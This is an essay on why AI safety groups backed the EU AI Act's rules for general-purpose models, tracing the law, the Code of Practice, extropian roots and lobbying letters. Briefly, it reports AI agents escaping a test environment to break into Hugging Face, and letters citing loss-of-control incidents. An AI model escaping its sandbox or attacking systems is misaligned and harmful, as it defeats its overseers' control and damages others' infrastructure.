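# AI safety advocates' support for the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models

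## The EU rules and the claim that AI safety has libertarian roots

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, came into force in August 2024. Part of it regulates companies that make general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, and places extra duties on the makers of the most capable ones. AI safety advocates, meaning groups and researchers outside those companies who work on policy mainly because they fear catastrophic harm from advanced AI, have backed that part of the law. Their support is hard to reconcile with a common account of the field's origins, which holds that AI safety grew out of a 1990s transhumanist movement whose members trusted markets and distrusted the state, and that the field kept that preference. People with that preference would be expected to oppose a broad European regulation.

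### What the Act asks of model makers

Most of the Act sorts AI by what people use it for. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, such as social scoring. The next covers high-risk uses, like software that sorts job applications or scores exams, and most of the law's requirements apply to these. Limited-risk uses have only transparency duties, and the Act leaves everything else largely unregulated.

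A model that can draft a contract, a poem or a phishing email has no single use, so it doesn't fit easily into the Act's risk categories. The Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, before this problem was pressing. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, write that ChatGPT took legislators by surprise. It was released on 30 November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January. The European Parliament added a definition of "foundation models" to its draft of June 2023. That autumn, several governments, including those of France, Germany, Italy and Spain, contested the Parliament's position. How to regulate these models was among the most disputed points, and negotiators reached a compromise only on 8 December, after 36 hours of talks.

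The final text uses the term "general-purpose AI model" instead of "foundation model". Such a model shows "significant generality", meaning it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other firms can build it into many products. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototypes until the company markets them. The law also separates the model from the system built on it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on a GPT model. Duties under this part of the Act fall on the provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market, wherever that company is based.

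"Significant generality" leaves a lot of room for argument, so the European Commission gives a working test in *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and the total roughly measures how much computing went into a model.

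A smaller group of models carries what the Act calls systemic risk. Under the definition included in the annotated text of *Article 55*, the risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and able to spread at scale as other companies build on the model. It must also have a significant effect on the Union market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission describes it more plainly as large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day, or from others with an equivalent impact. When enforcement began, the Commission gave a more concrete list, which The Brussels Times reported in *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026): cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation,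 damage to fundamental rights, and incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. AI safety writers were preoccupied with loss of control, in which people can no longer steer or stop an AI system, long before any legislature took it up.

The European Commission's *Article 51* page describes two ways a model can enter this group. Technical evaluation, using benchmarks and similar tools, may find that the model has high-impact capabilities. Or the Commission may decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. To make the first route workable, legislators added a presumption that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has high-impact capabilities unless its provider can show otherwise. That is a hundred times the threshold for counting as general-purpose.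 A compute threshold is practical because a company knows roughly how much computing it will use before it trains a model, but nobody can test the model's capabilities until it exists.

The threshold is also becoming outdated. In April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. The Act obliges the Commission to adjust the threshold when the state of the art requires it, and the Commission now says it is under review. Until the Commission changes it, the strict rules will cover more companies each year, even though no one has decided that they should.

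Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, and very little of it concerns catastrophe. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a provider must keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model, and give this to the authorities on request. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rights holders' choices to keep their works out of text and data mining, and it must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from the first two duties unless the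 model carries systemic risk.

AI safety advocates care about Article 55, which adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the Union from developing, selling or using the model. They must track serious incidents and report them, along with possible remedies, to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The article does not specify which tests a provider must run or how much risk is acceptable.

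### The dates

All of these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), models released on or after 2 August 2025 had to comply at once, while providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and restrict their sale. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office first used these powers on 29 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026), it sent formal questions about safety and security to developers it has not named, and sent other questions to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their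 training content.

The EU amended the Act for the first time a few days before enforcement began. The amending regulation, known in Brussels as the Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). It delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. It also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual imagery or child sexual abuse material. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported these delays alongside the start of enforcement for general-purpose models. Legislators who wanted to lighten the Act had eased the rules on uses such as hiring software and exam scoring, while the rules on general-purpose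 models, which are closest to the concerns of AI safety advocates, took effect on schedule.

### The Code of Practice

Because Articles 53 and 55 are so general, the Act provides for codes of practice that fill in the detail. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which covers these models, appeared on 10 July 2025. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, calls it a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts in a process with many stakeholders. Its transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 and concern every provider. The third chapter, on safety and security, corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only the few providers whose models carry systemic risk. Among other things, it commits them to write a safety framework, which is their own policy on which risks they test for and what they do when a risk becomes too high.

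Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties are in the Act and bind a provider whether it signs or not. Signing gives a provider an accepted way of showing compliance. The Commission and the member states, through the AI Board, have endorsed the Code as adequate for that purpose, and the Commission promises signatories less administrative burden and more legal certainty. A provider that doesn't sign must show by "alternative adequate means" that it complies, and the Commission judges whether those means are adequate. The arrangement is provisional. Once Europe's standards bodies publish a harmonised standard, a provider that follows it will be legally presumed to conform to the Act as far as the standard covers the Act's requirements. The Code does not give that presumption.

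The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code:

- from the United States and Canada, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and WRITER;
- among the rest, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI and Pleias, together with AI Studio Delta, Dweve and Open Hippo.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed the Safety and Security Chapter and nothing else, so it must find another way to show that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused altogether. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act, and Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, confirmed a year later that the company had still not signed. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers,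 are not on the list either.

A company may sign because it fears catastrophe, because it wants the lighter paperwork, or because its rivals have signed. The list is therefore weak evidence of what AI safety advocates believe, and none of these companies counts as an advocate here. The advocates' own position is clearer in a letter, described by Soares, that researchers and civil-society organisations sent to the Commission's leaders just before enforcement began. The signatories, including the AI risk group SaferAI, urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". People who had inherited a strong aversion to regulators would not normally urge one to do this.

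### The extropians and their heirs

AI safety's supposed libertarian roots go back to *Extropy*, a small magazine that Max More, a British philosopher, and Tom Bell, who later became a law professor, started in California in 1988. A few years later they founded the Extropy Institute. "Extropy" was their word for the opposite of entropy. The extropians were transhumanists, people who hope that technology will free humans from ageing, death and the limits of their own brains, and they expected this to happen fairly soon. Much of the movement's activity took place on an email list.

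More set out the movement's politics in its statement of belief, the Extropian Principles, which he revised several times. The versions from the early 1990s included "spontaneous order" among a handful of principles. The phrase is associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices and customs coordinate people better than any planner can. More used it to mean a preference for decentralised, voluntary cooperation over central command. Bell went further in his own writing and defended polycentric law, the idea that competing private bodies could supply law in place of a single state. People who expected new technology to save their lives objected to regulation even more, because they believed every delay would lead to deaths.

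The creed softened in 1998, when More revised it and replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society". Under the new heading he opposed authoritarian control and favoured the rule of law and a dispersal of power. A social democrat could agree with most of this. Anyone who traces today's policy views to the founding texts should say which version they mean.

Several people who later helped establish AI risk as a subject passed through this circle. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote to the extropian list as a teenager. In 2000 he co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at first to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI, and in the following years he turned to the argument that such an AI could kill everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought that argument to a wide public, also took part, as did Anders Sandberg, later his colleague at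 Oxford. The economist Robin Hanson published an early proposal for betting markets on scientific questions in *Extropy*. In 2006 Hanson and Yudkowsky began writing together on a blog, *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky's posts there led to LessWrong, the forum around which the "rationalist" community of the San Francisco Bay Area formed. Many effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good, first encountered the worry about AI there.

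The personal links are real, but they don't show how far libertarian politics spread through them. Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly because they wanted a group open to transhumanists of all political views, which suggests that Bostrom found the extropian movement too narrow.

### The claim as its proponents make it

The libertarian-roots claim holds that the field inherited a preference for markets and a distrust of state regulation from libertarians such as the extropians, and that this still shapes what its members ask for. Insiders make the claim as readily as critics do. The best-known critics, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, group extropianism with several other ideologies under the label "TESCREAL". One participant in an online argument among effective altruists used the claim to explain why people who expected AI to transform the world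 had so rarely considered that governments might react. He argued that libertarians dominated the Bay Area rationalist scene and held "a negative view of state/government effectiveness at a philosophical and ideological level", so they assumed that governments would not understand AI and would do nothing about it. He apologised for the harshness and granted that this was a stereotype, though one he thought most readers would recognise. Another participant agreed that the scene underrated the competence of governments.

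Some early writing supports the claim that AI safety has libertarian roots. Yudkowsky once wrote that there was good reason to be "allergic" to people who go around saying that technology has risks as well as benefits. He thought history showed too much caution, with "the many silent deaths of regulation" counting for less in public debate than "a few visible deaths of nonregulation". People make the same argument about medicines. Newspapers report it when an approved drug kills ten people, but nobody can name the thousands who died while a good drug waited for approval. Someone who reasons this way will judge any proposed licensing authority first by the deaths its delays would cause.

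The same argument among effective altruists also exposes a weakness in the claim. Its proponent listed libertarianism as one of four causes. The others were the rationalist maxim that politics ruins clear thinking, a belief that AI would improve too suddenly for any government to respond in time, and a habit of treating AI risk as a technical problem for engineers. Any of these could turn people away from regulation even if they had no libertarian convictions. The man he was answering said that he shared the libertarian background, but that it had led him to the opposite forecast, that governments regulate frightening new technologies by default and usually do it clumsily. Expecting governments to regulate is different from wanting them to, and only the latter is a preference that the field could have inherited.

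If the field did inherit this preference, its members should tend to propose market-friendly rules, which leave decisions about safety to companies, customers, insurers and courts. Liability is the clearest example. The state doesn't tell developers how to build a model, but a developer whose model does harm must pay, so it has a reason to take precautions. Insurance adds to this, because an insurer that has to cover the loss will inspect the developer and charge more for recklessness. Hanson proposed combining the two for runaway AI in a 2023 post called "Foom Liability". Disclosure rules require a company to publish what it knows and leave buyers, investors and journalists to react. With audits, a private assessor checks the company against a standard, and with company-set commitments the company writes the standard itself. The alternatives to market-friendly rules are outright bans, detailed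 state requirements on how to test and what to fix, and licences that a firm needs before it may train or release a model.

The prediction has a stronger and a weaker form. If AI safety inherited a rejection of all state regulation from libertarianism, then advocates' support for any binding law with fines counts against the claim. If it inherited only a tendency to prefer liability to licences, advocates could support the AI Act as long as its rules were mild, and some clearly are. The training summary is a disclosure rule, and companies write their own safety frameworks. Proponents of the claim seldom say which form they hold.

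AI safety advocates may have supported binding European rules because the field's libertarian roots are weaker than claimed, or absent. Or the field may have those roots and advocates supported the rules anyway, either because lawmakers in Brussels were the ones writing a law or because catastrophe is the one danger for which libertarians want the state to intervene.

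## What AI safety groups asked for in Brussels, 2021 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit with staff in the US and Europe, had begun lobbying on the AI Act within four months of the Commission's proposal. Its stated mission is to steer powerful technology towards benefiting life and away from "extreme large-scale risks". The *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* is dated 4 August 2021. FLI asked that companies consider their products' effects on society as well as on individuals, because software that barely affects any one voter can still swing an election.

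### Bringing general-purpose models into the law

The Commission's draft based duties on how an AI system was used, so the maker of a general-purpose system could stay outside the law while a small firm that built a hiring tool on it carried all the duties. In late 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of member-state governments, drafted an article confirming that selling a general-purpose system would not by itself bring the maker under the Act.

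FLI replied with finished legal text, which is in the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), a short paper from May of that year. Its draft article would have obliged the provider of any general-purpose system to:

- meet the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, and its other requirements for high-risk AI "to the fullest extent possible";
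- assess how people might foreseeably misuse the system;
- give users and other companies in the supply chain instructions and safety information;
- check regularly for new risks, including those that appear as people find new uses;
- register the system in the EU's database.

A further article would have required that, before going on sale, the system pass a conformity assessment, the EU's usual procedure for checking that a product meets the law. Manufacturers of many products do this check themselves, but FLI wanted it to involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved. The provider could attach the CE mark only after this assessment, as makers of medical devices do.

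FLI argued that the work of complying should fall on the companies able to do it. A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, make the large systems, and hundreds of smaller firms build on them. If the law ignored the makers, a European start-up would have to vouch for something it couldn't inspect. FLI took much of this reasoning from ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, and added examples of systems that spread extremist content, showed bias against Muslims or leaked personal data, and of a chatbot that told someone to commit suicide. The paper doesn't mention catastrophe, and a consumer group or small-business lobby could have made the same arguments.

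In October 2022 FLI published an open letter with ten civil-society organisations, among them the digital-rights groups EDRi, Access Now and Bits of Freedom, which work mostly on surveillance, privacy and discrimination. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) records that the signatories wanted duties to apply before a product reaches the market, and wanted developers and users to share them "according to their level of control, resources and capabilities". Their main argument was that any failure in the underlying system will be present in the hundreds of products that depend on it. The letter came out about a month before ChatGPT, so the signatories were not reacting to the public alarm that ChatGPT caused.

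### The recommendations of July 2023

By the summer of 2023 the Council and the Parliament had to reconcile their separate versions of the Act. FLI's recommendations for those talks went well beyond its draft of the year before. In *FLI Position Paper*, two FLI policy staff, Brakel and Uuk (2023), asked for independent certification before release. The Council's text provided for companies to carry out their own conformity assessments of general-purpose systems. Brakel and Uuk wanted a notified body involved, and accredited outside auditors to test each system for dangerous capabilities, unethical behaviour, potential use in weapons and society-wide risks. The auditors would sign off only if the developer could show adequate safeguards, disclose the remaining risks and follow established protocols. Brakel and Uuk wrote that "trusting private corporations to self-police" would not be enough.

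A certificate that a company needs before releasing a product is effectively a licence, and licensing is about as different from liability and disclosure as a rule can be. Of FLI's requests in Brussels, this one fits least well with an inherited distrust of the state.

The other requests were these:

- **Know-your-customer checks.** Banks must find out who their clients are and what they do with their accounts. Brakel and Uuk wanted model providers to do the same with companies that build on their systems, throughout the system's life. If a check turned up a risk, the provider would have to ask the customer to change its use, restrict or withdraw access, or take other suitable action. Microsoft and OpenAI, they noted, already favoured some form of this.
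- **Record-keeping.** Systems would log events automatically. A company that noticed a risk while using one would suspend its use and tell the provider.
- **No escape by disclaimer.** The Council's text exempted a provider that had "explicitly excluded all high-risk uses" in its instructions, unless it had reason to expect misuse. Brakel and Uuk wanted this clause gone, since any large company could write such a sentence and pass the whole burden to its customers.
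- **An AI Office.** An independent EU body would hold regular talks with developers and civil society, receive information about planned releases while systems were still in development, and give vetted researchers access to advanced models.
- **Duties in the Act itself.** Leaving them to later Commission measures would have delayed them past the Act's own deadlines.

Brakel and Uuk also asked for a change outside the rules on general-purpose models. Under the Parliament's draft, a system in one of the listed sensitive areas would count as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk, and they wanted that test to cover harm to "society as a whole" generally. Their example was Cambridge Analytica's targeting of voters in the Brexit referendum, which they thought had arguably done more harm in aggregate than to any one person. FLI had raised the same concern in 2021.

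The risks that preoccupy AI safety advocates do appear in this paper, alongside bias, disinformation and the costs to small firms. Brakel and Uuk warned that general-purpose systems could help non-state groups develop chemical, biological and cyber weapons cheaply, and they wanted the law to cover systems that act and plan over long periods, which ChatGPT at the time did not. They also claimed that strict rules can help an industry, citing commercial aviation, where the risk of dying fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008 while passenger traffic grew by 5% a year. Aviation did grow under heavy regulation, but this doesn't establish that the regulation caused the growth, or that a young industry would respond as an old one did.

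### The same demand from the field's critics

A few months earlier, in the spring of 2023, some of the sharpest critics of AI safety had made much the same demand. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies technology companies' power, published a policy brief with researchers from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and the Mozilla Foundation. One of its lead authors was Timnit Gebru, who co-coined the label "TESCREAL". More than 50 organisations and individuals signed the brief.

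They argued that general-purpose AI carries serious risks that companies further down the chain cannot fix, so the law must cover the development stage, when a company chooses its data and design. They said developers should not be able to avoid responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer. They also recommended the Council's broad definition of general-purpose AI, which Brakel and Uuk preferred for a similar reason: a law that covered only chatbots or only "foundation models" would soon have gaps.

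The two camps disagreed about testing. AI Now and its co-authors warned against writing narrow evaluation methods into law, because research on evaluation was unsettled and companies could turn evaluation into a "superficial checkbox exercise". They wanted wide consultation first, including people outside industry. FLI wanted auditors to test models on a range of benchmarks and refuse to certify those that failed. AI Now and its co-authors also based their arguments on harm already done, whereas FLI gave more attention to what future systems might do.

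So in 2023, support for binding duties on model makers was very little evidence of someone's intellectual roots. It came from people who regard the extropians as a malign influence and from the people they accuse of being the extropians' heirs. The demand for outside certification was more distinctive of FLI, because it depends on a confidence in testing that AI Now and its allies didn't share.

### The dispute of autumn 2023

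That autumn the negotiators considered a tiered scheme, with light duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most capable or widely used. Google set out its objections that October in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, which the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory has since put online.

Google wanted the Act to regulate general-purpose AI only in high-risk uses. For the most advanced models, it proposed that the Commission set up a code of practice with industry and AI experts. If legislators insisted on an extra tier, Google wanted the Act to state the objective and leave "voluntary codes or similar fora" to settle how to assess risks, which models to cover and what safeguards to require. It called it disproportionate to make every developer submit to adversarial testing by outsiders, citing trade secrets,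 a shortage of qualified testers and the lack of any agreed standard. It argued that companies should disclose their testing methods but not their results.

Google also had a serious argument against defining the top tier by the amount of computing used in training. Two developers could train models with the same number of operations, but only one might screen its data carefully and keep testing the model after release. A compute threshold would treat both models as equally dangerous. Better algorithms also let smaller models match larger ones, so a fixed threshold would miss some that matter. Google preferred to test what a model can do, and compared this to crash-testing cars instead of inspecting how the factory builds them. But a regulator needs some way to decide which models to test, and Google conceded that tests for this purpose were "still very nascent".

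In November the governments of France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper making a similar argument. They wanted the Act to regulate applications of AI and leave the underlying models to "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails. There would be no penalties at first, though the EU might add some later if companies broke their codes. France and Germany each had a domestic AI company to consider, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha respectively.

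The Future of Life Institute (FLI) responded to the three governments' arguments in *Protect the EU AI Act*. Some defenders of the proposal had compared a model to a hammer, whose maker can't stop anyone from hitting people with it. FLI answered that the gun lobby reasons the same way, and that restrictions on making and distributing a dangerous thing reduce deaths whoever ends up holding it. It rejected the idea that a model is not a product, since companies like OpenAI charge for access to theirs, and added that few other products can give people instructions for making malware, building weapons or spreading pathogens. FLI also argued that some work, such as governing the training data and testing the model's security, is possible only at the level of the model, and it wanted mandatory internal and external testing at that level.

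FLI argued that codes of conduct would change nothing, because companies could pick the rules they liked and nobody could punish a breach. It cited the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, which X, formerly Twitter, left without the Commission intervening. Model cards had existed since 2019, and many developers already published cards they had written themselves. FLI concluded that "voluntary codes of conduct and model cards are weak substitutes for mandatory regulation". In the most political line of the piece, it complained that self-regulation "outsources democratic decisions to private power", which is not how people who trust markets over governments usually describe voluntary arrangements between companies.

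FLI overstated its opponents' position when it wrote that the three governments wanted to exempt these models "from regulation entirely". The governments had proposed compulsory codes and left open the possibility of sanctions. But FLI was right that a company has little to fear from a code that it writes itself and that carries no fines.

The compromise that negotiators reached on 8 December gave each side part of what it wanted. The duties are binding, apply to the model, and carry fines, as FLI had wanted. Legislators adopted the compute threshold that Google had called unsuitable, but also Google's idea of a code of practice to supply the detail. FLI got its AI Office and the removal of the disclaimer clause. It did not get know-your-customer checks, and no outside auditor has to approve a model before release. Providers must evaluate models with systemic risk, but they may do so themselves.

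### The Code and the letter of June 2025

After that, advocates had to seek in the Code of Practice what they had failed to get into the Act. They ended up defending a voluntary code less than two years after FLI had dismissed voluntary codes as useless. This is more consistent than it looks, because the 2023 proposal would have replaced legal duties with codes, whereas the Code of Practice explains how to meet legal duties that apply, with penalties, even to companies that do not sign it.

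Drafting took nine months, and more than 1,000 people and organisations contributed. The companies pushed hard for lighter terms. On 25 June 2025, shortly before the final text was due, more than 40 academics and organisations wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. They included two Nobel laureates: Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI and who now warns of its dangers, and the economist Daron Acemoglu, whose public criticism of AI has been mainly about jobs and inequality. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has argued for years that people could lose control of advanced AI, also signed.

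According to CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*, the signatories wrote that the largest providers had "drastically scaled back transparency and the rigour of safety-testing" when they released models. CAIDP, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, is a Washington group concerned chiefly with rights and democracy, and Russell sits on its board. CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice* sets out three requests:

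1. Third-party testing should be mandatory for models with systemic risk, so that commercial pressure to release quickly doesn't decide whether a company's safeguards count as adequate.
2. The Code should have a procedure for regular updates, and a separate one for emergency amendments if a large-scale threat is imminent.
3. The AI Office's safety unit should grow to 100 people and the Office as a whole to 200, about the size of the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

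The signatories presented these requests as modest. They wrote that the Safety and Security Chapter would bind between five and fifteen companies and that much of it matched what those companies already did. They also argued, as FLI had in 2022, that weakening it would push the work onto start-ups and smaller firms. On testing, they asked for less than Brakel and Uuk had. Their three requests would make an outside test compulsory but would not make release depend on an auditor's certificate. The final Code partly met the request for outside testing. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59*, providers may have to bring in outside evaluators when a model poses greater risk than those already on the EU market.

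It is less clear whether the coalition also defended fundamental rights. An earlier draft let providers choose whether to assess several risks to rights and democracy. In March, the politicians who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission vice-president responsible for technology that this "was never the intention" of their deal (*Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, 2025). CADE attributes the same complaint to the June coalition, but CAIDP reports it as its own, separate from the coalition's letter. CAIDP is the more reliable source on its own statements, so the coalition as a whole probably didn't make the complaint. None of the three numbered requests in the coalition's letter concerns discrimination or privacy.

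Support for the letter nonetheless reached beyond people who worry about extinction. Catelijne Muller, the president of ALLAI, signed it, and in ALLAI's *Open Letter* she gave her reasons as protection from manipulation, mass surveillance by the police and social scoring. She compared companies that say they can't develop AI within the rules to a carmaker complaining about having to fit brakes. Most of her examples come from the Act's list of prohibited practices. Of the three, only harmful manipulation is also among the risks that the Code singles out.

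### Asking the Commission to use its powers

A year later, the advocates had turned to enforcement. In July 2026, days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, researchers and civil-society groups sent von der Leyen and Henna Virkkunen, the vice-president, the letter urging "confidence and resolve". CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia whose director signed, lists Yoshua Bengio, Russell and several members of the European Parliament among the other signatories. Bengio, who with Hinton helped found modern AI research, is one of the best-known scientists to warn of catastrophe. According to CERNAI, the signatories asked the Commission to make full use of its powers over models with systemic risk. The letter did not address AI used by employers, banks or police forces.

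The signatories asked for fines as well as inspections. They wrote, in a passage that Soares quotes, that "the credibility of the entire regime depends on penalties being used in appropriate circumstances". Chloé Touzet, policy lead at SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models and to begin with cyber risks, but said it shouldn't ignore biological risks or loss of control just because no visible "warning shot" had occurred.

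Cyber risk was an obvious place to start because, that month, AI agents running on OpenAI models had left a restricted test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release, and Uuk (2026) noted in FLI's *EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the break-in therefore fell into what the New York Times called a murky area.

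Staffing was still far below what the advocates had asked for. In July 2026 the AI safety team had 38 people, compared with the 100 requested a year earlier, and the whole AI Office had 145, compared with 200, according to figures a Commission official gave Soares. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank that works on AI risk, recommended at least 160 people for the supervision of general-purpose models alone by 2030, in a report summarised in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

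The most recent letter went to the heads of government in the European Council in November 2026. It came from Pour Demain, CeSIA (a French AI safety centre) and The Future Society (a non-profit that works on AI governance), joined by two members of the European Parliament and by Russell. They argued that the year's newest models had acquired dangerous abilities in cyberattack, and that AI systems had attacked European computer systems in loss-of-control incidents. The Commission had by then sent its first information requests to providers. According to the summary by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the signatories wanted it to continue through every available step, from evaluating models itself to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers report about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to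 verify those claims, including how much computing a company has used and how its models did in tests.

This is a version of FLI's July 2023 request for an independent auditor to check the company before release. Working with the law as it stands, these three groups instead wanted a public authority that could check the company's account afterwards.

### The rest of the Act

Most of the Act does not concern catastrophic risks or the most capable models, so the attempts to delay it in 2025 and 2026 tested how broadly safety advocates supported European regulation. On 3 July 2025, nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked for "a two-year 'clock-stop'", as Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported. They wanted the pause to cover both the duties on general-purpose models and the high-risk rules.

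EDRi responded within a week with its *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), the main public defence of the whole law. The signatories opposed any delay to any part of it. They included Amnesty International, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, the European consumer organisation BEUC, the European Disability Forum and a federation of public-sector unions. Of the five safety groups prominent in these campaigns, only The Future Society was among the 43 organisations listed, while FLI, SaferAI, Pour Demain and CeSIA were not. A missing signature is weak evidence by itself, since a group may never have received the letter or may have been busy with something else, and the Code came out the next day.

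The June coalition might have balked at some of the July letter. Two weeks after the coalition had praised the Code as proportionate and carefully made, the letter listed it among the parts of the process that civil society had criticised as "heavily influenced by industry". The letter's signatories, which included consumer and digital-rights groups, also regretted that the Commission had withdrawn its AI Liability Directive, a market-friendly measure that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue.

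Digital-rights organisations led the resistance to the Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 with a delay to the high-risk rules. The Act lets a company decide that its own system is not high-risk even though it falls in a sensitive area, but requires the company to register that decision publicly. Access Now's joint appeal, *A call to EU legislators*, opposed deleting the registration requirement. Signatories warned that without it, providers could avoid the law's core obligations. Amnesty International's *Open Letter* defended the same part of the Act. After the final deal, AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* criticised the process for letting powerful companies treat the period before a law applies as a "second chance" to weaken it.

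FLI had once taken a position on that safeguard. In 2023 Brakel and Uuk objected to letting companies judge for themselves whether their systems were risky, because the firm that profits from a product would then decide whether it was safe to sell. By 2026 FLI's tone was cooler. When the Parliament voted by 569 to 45 for its version of the Omnibus, the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* reported that the delay would leave time for guidance and standards to be ready, which was the reason the delay's supporters gave. The newsletter's neutrality is weak evidence of FLI's position, since it is meant to inform lawyers and officials rather than to campaign. FLI also remains interested in the rest of the Act. In the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), Uuk and a colleague commented on the Commission's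 procedures for enforcing the law against AI systems, as distinct from models, and asked for better protection for third parties who give the Commission information.

Small businesses could support the model rules while opposing others in the Act. In 2023 FLI quoted the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 firms, on the unfairness of burdening companies that merely build on someone else's model. The Alliance's *Joint Letter* later asked the Commission to delay the high-risk rules because the technical standards weren't ready. The Alliance's members would have to comply with those rules themselves, whereas the duties on general-purpose models fall mainly on a few much larger companies, most of them American.

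Safety advocates had no such commercial reason to treat the two parts of the Act differently, but their effort was just as uneven. They wrote letters, proposed staffing levels and drafted legal text for the rules on the most capable models. After the law passed, their clearest public defence of the high-risk rules was The Future Society's signature on a letter that others had organised. The Omnibus left the model rules unchanged, so the groups that cared most about those rules could let it go through without losing what they had campaigned for.

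## The view that this support counts against the libertarian-roots claim

AI safety advocates campaigned for binding rules and their enforcement, whereas someone who distrusts the state might only have put up with a European law that was coming anyway. In 2023 FLI asked for certification before release, which the Act doesn't require, and opposed the codes of conduct that three governments offered in place of binding duties. In 2026 SaferAI and others asked the Commission to use its fines. It would be odd for a field that had inherited a preference for markets and a distrust of regulators to campaign for these things. The simplest explanation is that it inherited no such preference, or has since lost it.

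### What the advocates asked for and turned down

Like FLI, other groups proposed rules for general-purpose models. For the same negotiations, RCG, an international science-policy organisation that works on risks from advanced AI, drafted a legal definition of "frontier models". It would have covered models trained above a threshold set by "benchmarking authorities" if they might have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. RCG wanted third parties to evaluate these models. The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) sorted general-purpose AI into tiers and proposed legal requirements for each tier and ways to enforce them. FLI's request was broader. Brakel and Uuk wanted a single set of duties for every general-purpose system because they feared that companies would arrange their products to avoid a stricter class.

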